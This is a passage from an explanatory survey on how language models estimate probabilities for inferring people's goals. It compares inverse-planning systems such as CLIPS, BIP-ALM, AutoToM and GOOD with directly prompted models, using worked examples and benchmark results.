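The test items had a hidden cause in place of a goal and concerned subjects such as faulty machines and unreliable news sources. Each model estimated every term in a separate conversation. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the values computed from its estimated terms, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. In log-odds, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 log-odds equals about 2.5 percentage points.

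Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from random variation between wordings, which averaging over prompts would reduce. Gemini's gap was 0.28 after Potash corrected for this variation, so averaging wouldn't help.

A designer can also impose coherence by adjusting the model's stated probabilities to obey the rules of probability, or by training the model to be coherent. Potash describes Scientist AI, a proposal by the research organization LawZero that penalizes inconsistent probabilities during training. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies, but the proof doesn't identify that set. Breaking a question into parts doesn't always improve the answer.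 When Gemini's direct answer and the sum of its answers to the parts disagreed badly, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time, whereas for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were off from the truth by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times the gap between its own estimates. The observers at the fork were all perfectly coherent but disagreed about what the woman wanted.

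A language model's probabilities can also be incoherent because they depend on the order in which it generates text. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, point out that generating a hypothesis and then an answer gives a different joint distribution from generating the answer first, although probability theory requires the two to match. Their system, which chooses questions to ask a user, uses the hypothesis-first distribution because the possible answers are usually much simpler than the possible hypotheses.

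### Post-training and temperature fitting

A model trained only to predict text does best when its probabilities match frequencies. If 70% of people in some situation answer yes, the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.7. But if raters prefer "yes" during post-training, the model maximizes its reward by answering yes every time. Developers usually limit how far post-training can move a model from its starting point, but it still pushes the model towards a narrower distribution.

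Narrowing makes behavior look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose people with goal A say yes 70% of the time and people with goal B say yes 30% of the time. With equal priors, a single "yes" should give a posterior of 0.70 for A. If post-training has pushed the model's probabilities to 0.97 and 0.03, the posterior is 0.97.

Training can also shift a model's probabilities towards a chosen target. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. Choudhury and colleagues found that their language models put too much probability on a few hypotheses, even at high temperature and with careful prompts. They therefore discarded the hypotheses that contradicted the user's earlier answers and gave the rest equal weight. They did not compare models before and after post-training, so their result doesn't show that post-training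 caused the problem.

Temperature fitting is meant to correct overconfidence. The designer raises every likelihood to the power 1/T and chooses the T that best fits data from people whose goals are known, but such data are scarce. In the café example, T = 2 reverses the squaring and brings the posterior back from 0.94 to 0.80. With equal priors, changing T never changes which goal is most probable.

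A single T also can't correct errors that differ from case to case. Potash found that lasting inconsistencies mostly varied between items, and that the small shared biases differed in direction from model to model. Post-training can create such errors. A model trained to be polite will underestimate how often people say rude things. This error cancels if it is the same for every goal, but it probably doesn't cancel if one of the goals is to get a refund from an unhelpful company.

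### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the probability of the answer is then an average over all the reasoning texts the model could have written:

P(answer) = the sum over reasoning texts of P(reasoning text) × P(answer | reasoning text)

Suppose 60% of the possible reasoning texts conclude that the woman will turn left, and the other 40% conclude the opposite. The model gives "left" a probability of 0.99 after a text of the first kind and 0.01 after one of the second. The overall probability of "left" is about 0.60, but an observer who reads the label's probability after one text will see either 0.99 or 0.01 and think the model is nearly certain. So even if commercial reasoning models returned token probabilities again, the observer would have to sample several reasoning texts and average the resulting probabilities.

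Reasoning does help models combine evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The player tries some buttons and then names the biased one. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average. However, a system that infers goals by Bayes' rule can combine the evidence with ordinary arithmetic and needs the language model only for the likelihoods.

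Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make stated probabilities more coherent. The two most coherent models in Potash's test used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. A model's answers also didn't become more coherent when it happened to reason for longer about the same question. Averaging over reasoning texts also takes a lot of computation, since ten texts for each of five candidate goals means fifty runs to interpret a single remark.

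## Gridworld instructions: a language model scores speech and a planner scores actions

Using a language model to estimate fewer probabilities can limit the harm from unreliable ones. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 scores only what a person says, while an ordinary planner that assumes noisy rationality scores how she moves.

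### From a gem to a sentence

In the game Doors, Keys & Gems, a human and a robot move around a small grid. The human wants one of four colored gems, and the robot helps her get it but can't pick up gems itself. Locked doors block some routes. A key opens one door of its color and then disappears, and the players can pass keys to each other when they stand on neighboring squares. An observer watches both players, hears the human's instruction and must infer which gem they are trying to get.

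The behavior model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with a shared goal. This isn't quite true, because the robot doesn't know the goal at the start, but it means the observer doesn't have to model what the human believes about the robot's beliefs. For each gem, the program goes through these steps:

1. The planner works out how much each possible move would add to the cost of reaching the gem, and turns those costs into noisily rational probabilities.
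2. The program takes the cheapest joint plan and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as the robot unlocking a door or handing over a key. The researchers defined these "salient" actions by hand.
3. If the plan contains any salient actions, the human speaks with a probability of 0.95. Otherwise she speaks with a probability of 0.05.
4. Curie, a version of GPT-3, gives the probability of her exact words. Its prompt contains the salient actions, written as code, and seven examples of such code paired with English sentences.

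The observer then applies Bayes' rule, with equal priors for the four gems:

P(gem | words, moves) ∝ P(gem) × P(words | plan for that gem) × the product of P(move | plan for that gem) over both players' moves

In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The robot and the other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The red gem is closer to the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" With invented numbers for Curie's scores, the calculation looks like this:

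| Gem | Request in the plan | P(she speaks) | P(her words, if she speaks) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Unlock the blue door | 0.95 | 0.02 | 49% |
| Yellow | Unlock the blue door | 0.95 | 0.02 | 49% |
| Red | Unlock the red door | 0.95 | 0.0004 | 1% |
| Green | None | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

For this, Curie mostly needs to give the word "blue" a higher probability after code that mentions blue than after code that mentions red, which doesn't require understanding mazes. Language models tend to repeat words from their context, and this helps because the code describes the request that the sentence should express.

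The instruction doesn't indicate whether the human wants the blue gem or the yellow one, so the remaining evidence must come from the moves. The robot fetches the blue key and opens the door, which fits both goals. Suppose the human's next step is on the lowest-cost route to the blue gem but would add 2 to the cost of reaching the yellow one. At β = 1, and if the map is otherwise symmetrical, that step is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if she wants the blue gem, which raises the posterior for blue to 88%.

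### Agreement with observers and accuracy about goals

Ying and colleagues tested the system on 20 animated scenarios in six mazes. They recruited 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. The animations paused at several points, and participants ticked every gem that seemed likely to be the goal. The correlation between the system's probabilities and the average human answers was 0.96 with instructions and 0.93 without.

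Agreement with observers isn't the same as being right. The paper also gives the average probability placed on the true goal:

| | Before any move | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Participants, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Program, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Participants, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

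The program was slightly more accurate than the participants, so a perfect imitation of them would have been worse at finding the goal. The table also shows the value of the instructions more clearly than the correlations do, because the correlations pool all the pauses, including those near the end of an animation, when the moves have already revealed the goal. When the researchers hid the instructions from the program but not from the participants, the correlation fell only to 0.87, but before the first move the program could only guess among four gems.

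The researchers generated the moves with an automated planner instead of recording human players, edited some of the moves by hand, and wrote the instructions themselves. The high accuracy therefore shows only that the program recovers the goals of players who behave roughly as it assumes. The researchers also chose β = 1 because it gave the best overall agreement with the participants, although agreement stayed high across a wide range of values.

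### CLIPS: from observer to assistant

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned the observer into a robot assistant called CLIPS, which has to both infer the human's goal and help her reach it.

This requires changing the inference. An outside observer can use both players' moves as evidence, but the robot must ignore its own moves. If it has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of the human's plan, it will conclude that she has a goal she can reach without help.

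CLIPS also allows for incomplete instructions. It assumes that the human mentions a random selection of the salient actions in her plan, and adds up the probabilities of all the commands she could have meant:

P(words | plan) = the sum over commands of P(command | plan) × P(words | command)

In one test problem, the human asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

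The robot may still be unsure of the goal when it has to act. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of reaching each goal after that action, averaged using the goals' posterior probabilities. In another problem, the human asks the robot to unlock "the red door" when there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the blue gem has a probability of 2/3, door 2 leads to a cost of 10 if the human wants blue and 50 if she wants green, and door 3 leads to a cost of 12 either way. The expected cost is 23.3 for door 2 and 12 for door 3, so the robot should open door 3, which CLIPS did. A variant that drew one goal at random from the posterior and pursued it opened door 2 in 66% of cases.

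Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator where the goals include setting a table and gathering ingredients. In one of the household problems, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. The comparison systems included versions of CLIPS that used only the instruction or only the human's actions. A "literal" assistant used a language model to interpret the words without considering the human's goal. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the rules and a picture of the gridworld and answered directly.

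In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. The GPT-4V figures come from a corrected version of *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

| Method | Gridworld: probability of true goal | Gridworld: precision / recall | Household: probability of true goal | Household: precision / recall |
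|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| Literal (more efficient version) | – | 0.65 / 0.54 | – | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | – | – |

CLIPS's inferences about goals also correlated strongly with participants' judgments, at 0.93 compared with 0.10 for GPT-4V. Combining speech and movement helped, though much of the benefit of speech is that it arrives early. When the actions-only gridworld assistant could keep watching the human while it helped, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88. The human was again a simulation that followed a near-optimal plan.

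The comparison with GPT-4V, a model from 2023, is weak evidence against using a language model alone. CLIPS received the exact position of every object as code, while GPT-4V received a single picture and no worked examples. GPT-4V invented labels and missed doors that stood in front of gems, but its reasoning about what keys are for was mostly sensible. The test therefore probably measured image recognition more than goal inference.

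In one gridworld problem, CLIPS inferred the wrong goal because the human's moves were inefficient for the gem she wanted, and it then confidently gave the wrong help.

### LaBToM: statements about belief

In CLIPS, the human can see the whole map. But people often act on false beliefs, and observers talk about those beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaBToM, a program that evaluates statements about the beliefs of a player who is searching boxes for hidden keys. One such statement is "The player believes that box 3 is empty."

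A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the sentence into a logical formula. "Might", for example, means that the player considers something at least 20% likely. Inverse planning then infers the player's goal and beliefs together from her moves, and the program calculates how well the evidence supports the formula. The language model's role is even narrower than in CLIPS, since it only translates sentences and supplies no likelihood for the player's actions or words.

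LaBToM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the best GPT-4o prompt, which included a written account of the player's moves and some human ratings of other sentences. GPT-4o did worse when the picture was replaced with a description of the map in code, so poor image recognition can't fully explain its lower correlation. But these correlations again measure only agreement with people, and sometimes the difference was over what a word means. When a player walked confidently to a closed box, LaBToM gave the claim that she knew what was inside some credit, while people were more reluctant to call it knowledge before she had looked.

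### Why confine the language model to speech?

The main argument for this division of labor is that people can see and change the assumption about rationality. It is much harder to change one assumption in a language model's weights and leave the rest alone. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that a real person might prefer to leave more of the work to the robot than their planner assumed. In the gridworld version of CLIPS, they addressed this by adding four possible sets of action costs, some of which assign higher costs to the human's own work. They also replaced the fixed β with a prior over its values. In LaBToM, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.10 when the player was assumed to already know where the keys were, which shows how much the inference depends on modeling false beliefs.

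Dividing the work this way also limits the errors the language model can introduce. The model has to predict how people phrase a request, but the planner determines what they would request, so a stereotype about what people want can have little effect on the score. If someone speaks unusually, the model may give her words a low probability under every goal, but most of that error cancels when the goals are compared.

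But this also means the systems don't test Armstrong's proposal, because the normative assumptions about how goals lead to actions are still in a planner that people wrote.

Writing that planner takes a lot of work, because someone has to encode the map, the rules and the salient actions. The household tasks also required a hand-derived formula for the remaining cost. The goals come from a fixed list, and the table-setting goals cover only one to four place settings, so CLIPS would infer the wrong goal for someone setting a table for five. CLIPS also scores the words against every command on a list, which becomes impractical when there are many goals and actions.

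Assuming noisy rationality can also cause problems. Ying and colleagues found informally that a human who stood still for a few extra steps could disrupt the inference. They make an even stricter assumption about speech than about movement, that every request comes from the optimal plan. A person who overlooks a shorter route or forgets to mention a key violates that assumption.

Later systems automate some of the work that was done by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write each game's rules and list of possible goals as code. A planner that assumes noisy rationality then did the inference. The combined system matched human judgments better than the alternatives they tested, including OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, whose agreement with people varied much more from game to game. The games were still small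 grids, and the prompt specified which actions were possible.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list of goals for cooking tasks with proposals from a language model. The model proposes dishes the person might be making, revises the proposals as she cooks, and scores how well each one fits what she has said and done. This method can handle recipes nobody listed in advance, but its scores don't come from an explicit model of how people act, so there is no β to adjust when the scores are wrong.

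## Household actions: a language model scores what people do

In CLIPS, a language model scores what a person says, and a hand-coded planner scores how she moves. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) let a language model score the moves instead. They tested it on videos of a simulated person searching an apartment for an everyday object, with questions about what she wants and where she thinks it is.

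### From a video to a likelihood ratio

The benchmark has 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs, based on 134 videos from VirtualHome, the simulator that CLIPS used for its household tasks. Each question comes with a clip and a written description of the apartment and the person's actions, and some questions require both. In one clip, Emily passes a wine glass on the kitchen table without picking it up, then heads towards some cabinets and possibly a microwave. According to the text, the microwave contains a cupcake. An observer who combines the clip and the text can infer that Emily is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass.

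Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The method, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), goes through these steps:

1. A vision program lists the objects in each frame and how they relate to each other. In the experiments, it received the correct object outlines and body positions from the simulator.
2. GPT-4 translates the text into symbols such as In(apple, fridge). The program merges the two lists and keeps the text's version where they conflict.
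3. GPT-4 also turns the two possible answers into two hypotheses, each of which pairs a goal with a belief.
4. The program tracks what the person could have seen, and keeps a list of places where she might still expect to find the object.
5. A language model receives the goal, the state of the apartment and that list. The program then reads off the probability of the action the person actually took.

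The language model is GPT-J or LLaMA 2, two small open-weight models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on simulated searches. With equal priors, the program compares the hypotheses like this:

P(hypothesis 1 | actions) / P(hypothesis 2 | actions) = ratio for the latest action × ratio for the belief × ratio for the earlier actions

The belief ratio compares how plausible each belief is, given what the person has seen. The other two ratios compare how probable her actions are under each hypothesis.

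In one question, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that holds two cupcakes and a plate. Does she think there is a water glass inside? Her earlier actions cancel because both answers give her the same goal. For the latest action, the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 gives:

P(opens microwave | wants a glass, thinks one is inside) / P(opens microwave | wants a glass, thinks none is inside) = 1.82

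The program therefore correctly answers that she thinks there is a glass inside, although there isn't one. GPT-4 chose the other answer when asked directly.

In another question, Karen, who wants either a plate or a salmon, opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. Opening the oven favors the plate, but closing it favors the salmon, because someone who wanted the plate would have taken it. The combined likelihood ratio for the two actions was 1.32 in favor of the salmon. If, for example, someone who wanted the salmon was half as likely to open the oven as someone who wanted the plate, she must have been 2.64 times as likely to close it.

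These ratios are surprisingly small. With equal priors, they give posteriors of only 65% and 57%, although both cases seem fairly clear to a person. At the fork in the road, an observer would get a ratio of 1.82 by assuming β = 0.6, which describes a rather erratic walker. The benchmark doesn't penalize small ratios, because an answer counts as correct whenever the ratio is on the right side of 1. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes reliance on multiple-choice tests as a key limitation of BIP-ALM and similar systems. A robot deciding whether to fetch the salmon would need an accurate probability, and it would rarely have just two candidates to compare.

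### Accuracy by type of question

Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people to answer a sample of 120 questions using the video, the text or both. The table shows percentage accuracy with both video and text.

| Type of question | People | GPT-4V, asked directly | BIP-ALM, GPT-J | BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: about to open a container that holds the object | 95.8 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
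| Belief: about to open a container that doesn't hold it | 96.7 | 13.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Belief: passed a container and never went back to it | 100 | 59.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Goal: walks to a container that holds a candidate object | 90.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 62.7 |
| Goal: the same, but she thinks that object isn't there | 91.7 | 26.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Goal: opens a container and closes it empty-handed | 83.3 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 72.0 |
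| Goal: on a path towards a more distant object | 88.9 | 52.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 75.3 | 76.7 |

GPT-4V's lowest scores are far below 50%, so it wasn't guessing. On questions about false beliefs, it apparently confused what was in the container with what the person thought was in it. Jin and colleagues suspect that it failed on the closed containers because it assumed the goal was one of the objects inside.

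### Bayesian structure and fine-tuning

BIP-ALM differs from direct questioning in two ways, since it uses inverse planning and a fine-tuned model. Jin and colleagues also ran it without fine-tuning, which makes it possible to separate the two. These are the results with text only, where the same language models also answered the questions directly:

| Language model | Questions | Asked directly | Inverse planning, not fine-tuned | Inverse planning, fine-tuned |
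|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Beliefs | 49.0 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| GPT-J | Goals | 52.3 | 46.3 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | Beliefs | 56.3 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | Goals | 44.3 | 48.7 | 58.7 |

Inverse planning and fine-tuning each add about 10 percentage points, averaged over all the questions. But almost all of the gain from inverse planning is on questions about beliefs. On questions about goals, the likelihoods from the original models did no better than chance, and adding the video barely changed that. Some of the gain on beliefs must also come from GPT-4's translation and from the code that tracks where the person has looked, neither of which the models had when they answered directly.

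Better prompts can also close part of the gap. Two worked examples raised GPT-4's text-only accuracy from 48.0% to 66.2%, which is higher than BIP-ALM achieved without fine-tuning. However, with those examples GPT-4 got every question of one goal type right and every question about closed containers wrong, so it may have learned a shortcut from them.

A much larger language model doesn't remove the need for fine-tuning. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* used Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as the behavior model, compared with 6 or 7 billion for the models in BIP-ALM. Without fine-tuning, it reached 82.0% on beliefs but 60.0% on goals, and only 21.3% on the closed containers. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters and used the change in its probabilities to correct the large one:

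P(action) ∝ P(action, large model) × P(action, small model after fine-tuning) / P(action, small model before fine-tuning)

If fine-tuning doubles the small model's probability that someone looking for salmon closes the oven, the formula also doubles the large model's probability, before rescaling. This adjustment raised accuracy to 87.1% on beliefs and 77.1% on goals. Average accuracy across the seven question types rose from 69.4% to 81.3%, and stayed near 80% when the researchers moved the questions to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space.

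The same paper has the newest scores for models asked directly. With text only, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, compared with 77.8% for the combined method and 82.5% for people. On the closed containers, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.0%, while GPT-4 had scored 2.7%. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and the gap may well have narrowed or closed since then, so the results don't show that inverse planning still beats asking a current model directly.

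### A planner behind the simulated people

The people in the videos are simulated, and a planner chooses their actions. They see everything in a room except what is inside closed containers. Jin and colleagues took 20,000 training examples from 1,000 videos made in the same way, so the fine-tuned model learned how probable each action is for this planner. Some of what it learned applies to real people, who also tend to take the plate if they want it. But a real person can walk past a wine glass she wants because she is distracted, and the model could not learn that from its training data.

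The planner also determines which answers are correct. To write a question, a program simulated the planner under each possible goal and belief, and ruled out the hypotheses that didn't fit the person's actions. It then paired a hypothesis that was still possible with one it had ruled out. People's 93% accuracy shows that they mostly agree with these answers. But a behavior model that shares the planner's assumptions has an advantage on this test, even if those assumptions are wrong about real people.

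Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with real behavior. Three people who hadn't seen the system before controlled the simulated person in two new apartments, and their searches produced 120 questions. BIP-ALM answered 77.0% correctly with LLaMA 2 and 76.6% with GPT-J, about the same as on the main test. GPT-4V answered 48.9% correctly.

This is encouraging, but the participants were carrying out assigned goals through a computer interface, which leaves less room for habit and distraction than a real kitchen. The questions also came from the same procedure, which could have discarded the true explanation of a person's mistake if it used the planner to rule out hypotheses here too. The paper reports results on these videos only for the fine-tuned versions, so it doesn't show whether training on the planner helped or hurt with real people.

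### Helping, hindering and lying

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye et al., 2024) extended the approach to two people who may help or hinder each other. Its benchmark has 900 three-option questions about 225 simulated interactions. In one interaction, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet that doesn't contain one. She is probably trying to hinder him if she knows what is in the cabinet, but she may be trying to help if she doesn't.

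LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) therefore gives each hypothesis three parts: what the person believes about the apartment, whether she wants to help, hinder or act independently, and what she thinks the other person wants. GPT-4o estimates the probability of each thing she does and says, given the hypothesis and everything both people have done and said so far. Suppose she puts a potato in the fridge and then tells the other person that there is one in the fridge. GPT-4o gives that sentence a low probability if she wants to hinder him, so it is evidence that she doesn't.

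LIMP scored 76.6% and people scored 93.5%. Among models asked directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best at 56.4%, and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. LIMP scored 55.3% without inverse planning, so inverse planning added about 21 points, this time without fine-tuning. On questions about whether someone was helping or hindering, LIMP scored 67.7% and GPT-4o 39.6%. Shi and colleagues explain that it is easier for a language model to write a lie than to recognize one. BIP-ALM, whose language model was fine-tuned on solitary searches, scored 33.9%, about what guessing would give.

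Ordinary text probably contains more about people who lie or help than about the exact order in which someone opens kitchen cabinets. That could explain why GPT-4o needed no fine-tuning here, though it is also a much stronger model than GPT-J. However, the program that simulated the two people used a language model in generating what they said, so their sentences may have been easier for GPT-4o to predict than those of real people. LIMP also needs log-probabilities, which many newer commercial models don't return.

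### AutoToM: the language model also builds the behavior model

In BIP-ALM and LIMP, researchers decided in advance which mental variables to include, but in AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4o choose them. AutoToM starts with the latest action and the variables that seem necessary. GPT-4o estimates the probability of an action given a goal and a belief, and also the probability of a belief given what the person has seen. If the resulting posterior is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier action.

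For example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The program estimated the probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model, which contained only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believed, gave 0.50. After the program added her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of arranging the roses, the probability rose to 0.97.

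The program decides when to stop by scoring each model:

Score = −(entropy of the posterior) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two equally likely answers it is 0.693. The program stops once the score reaches −0.693, so with three mental variables, a posterior of about 67% for one of two answers is enough to stop it. The rule doesn't test whether that answer is right, so if GPT-4o's likelihood at the first step strongly favors the wrong one, the program stops before it uses the evidence that might correct the error.

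AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA, while GPT-4o asked directly scored 44.0%. On questions about goals, AutoToM raised accuracy from 32.3% to 62.3%, which is still only 12 points better than guessing. When the researchers specified the variables themselves, the overall score was 79.8%, so automating that step lowered the score by about 4 points. On MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 81.4% and GPT-4o scored 63.6%. GPT-4o did better here than in the tests by Shi and colleagues, where it had to interpret video frames instead of reading a prepared text. AutoToM averaged about 30 calls to the language model per question across five benchmarks.

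### Rationality without β

Replacing the planner with a language model doesn't remove the assumption that people act rationally. In AutoToM, the researchers wrote this assumption into the prompt, which includes the instruction that "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely" unless the person wants to hinder someone. GPT-4o then judges whether the person's action is likely or unlikely. Its estimate depends partly on what it has learned about people and partly on a model of behavior that the researchers wrote in English.

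The wording can also distort the likelihood, because GPT-4o is instructed to call an action likely if it is possible, even if it isn't certain. Suppose someone who wants a cupcake knows it is in the microwave and goes there 90% of the time. Someone who wants a wine glass doesn't know where one is, and goes to each of ten containers, including the microwave, 10% of the time. Walking to the microwave is then nine times as probable for the first person. But it is possible for both, so GPT-4o may call it likely for both and miss most of the evidence for the cupcake.

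With noisy rationality, β shows how strongly a single action counts as evidence. With a language model, a designer has to work this out from examples. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark is looking for a salmon and is about to open a microwave. AutoToM gave a probability of 0.998 that he thinks there is a salmon inside. At the fork, an observer would need β = 6.2 to become that certain from one turn, about ten times the value that matches BIP-ALM's ratio for Elizabeth. The questions about Mark and Elizabeth aren't identical, but in both a person is about to open a microwave, which is nearly conclusive evidence under AutoToM and weak evidence under BIP-ALM. Both systems get full credit for multiple-choice accuracy. The restaurant experiment by Gelpí and colleagues was more informative about such differences because it compared whole posteriors.

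The assumption about how reliably people act is also harder to change when a language model scores the actions. In CLIPS, a prior over β can allow for a less reliable person. To do the same in BIP-ALM, a designer would have to make new videos with a clumsier planner and fine-tune the model again. Fitting a temperature is easier, but it doesn't add information about which mistakes people make. In AutoToM, a designer could change "very unlikely" to "unlikely", but would have to test how much that changes the results.

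When a person searches an apartment alone, the language model mainly makes the calculation faster. It saves little work on building a planner, because a suitable one had already been used to make the videos and to do inverse planning in the program that wrote the questions. When two people talk and may deceive each other, Shi and colleagues consider a purpose-built planner extremely difficult to write and slow to run. Losing β is easier to accept in that case, because there may be no other usable behavior model.

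## Inferring goals from conversation and choosing what to ask

In conversation, an assistant can learn what a person wants from what she says and by asking her, without having to infer it from her actions alone. But nobody has a list of everything a person might want in an open conversation, or a formula for how likely she is to make a particular remark. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD (Goals for Open-ended Dialogue), a system that uses language models to propose possible goals and estimate how likely her remarks would be under each one. Ma described this version in a master's thesis, and a later paper changed how the inference works.

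### Role-playing a person with a goal

In GOOD, goals are sentences such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles". To score a remark, the program prompts a language model to role-play a person with one of these goals, gives it the conversation so far, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the user's remark. It repeats this for every goal on the list. The method needs an open-weight model, and the thesis used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

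Suppose the user says, "I'd like something sweet." A person who wants cocoa is more likely to say this than one who wants noodles, so let the probabilities be 0.004 and 0.001 (invented numbers). GOOD then divides each by their sum:

P(remark | goal) = probability of the remark in that role / the sum of the same quantity over all goals on the list

This gives 0.8 for cocoa and 0.2 for noodles. These numbers add up to 1 over the goals, so they aren't strictly likelihoods, which should add up to 1 over everything the person might say. But both were divided by the same number, which cancels in Bayes' rule. If the prior for cocoa is 0.3, the posterior is 0.63 with or without the division.

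Dividing by the total hides how well the goals fit. If the remark had probabilities of 0.000004 and 0.000001 under the two goals, the result would still be 0.8 and 0.2, although such low probabilities might mean that the user wants something else. The results also aren't comparable between rounds, because adding a goal to the list lowers the numbers for all the others even if the user has said nothing new.

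The likelihood of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of each remark, given the goal and everything said before it. The pseudocode in the thesis includes the earlier remarks in the context but ranks the goals only by the probability of the latest one, so it can lose earlier evidence about the goal. Suppose the user first asks for something sweet, which favors cocoa by 4 to 1, and then adds that it should be warm, which is equally likely under both goals. The product still favors cocoa by 4 to 1, but the latest remark alone gives 1 to 1.

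### Noticing that a goal is missing

GOOD partly addresses the case where the true goal isn't on its list by adding an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If the user says, "I'd like something refreshing", the remark is more probable from a person in general than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles. The Unspecified Goal then scores highest, so GOOD prompts a language model to propose new goals based on the conversation and scores the whole list again. If the Unspecified Goal still scores highest, the robot does nothing. Otherwise, GOOD passes the few most likely goals to a planner, which can choose actions that help with several of them.

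The list starts with only the Unspecified Goal, so the first remark always triggers new proposals. After that, the program proposes new goals only if no listed goal makes the remark more likely than it would be from an average person. This test detects remarks that fit nothing on the list, but it can miss a goal that resembles a listed one. If the user wants ice cream, which isn't listed, and asks for something sweet, a listed goal of cocoa will probably make the remark more likely than the Unspecified Goal does, so the program won't propose more goals.

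GOOD also removes goals to save computation, since every goal on the list requires another run of the language model. It drops a goal that has been the least likely for more than a set number of rounds. It also asks a language model which goals are irrelevant or unsafe. But an unsafe goal can still be what the person wants. If GOOD deletes that goal, Bayes' rule shifts its probability to the remaining goals, and the robot becomes more confident about something the person never wanted. It would be better to keep the goal on the list and refuse to help with it.

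Ma and colleagues tested the inference step separately on science questions with five possible answers. GPT-4o-mini rephrased each answer four times, which made 20 "goals". The program then looked for the goal that made the original wording of the correct answer most likely, and any of that answer's four rephrasings counted as correct. The small Llama 3 scored 94.4% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered accuracy by only one or two points. However, the task mostly requires matching a sentence to its own paraphrase, so these scores don't show that the model can predict what people with a particular goal tend to say.

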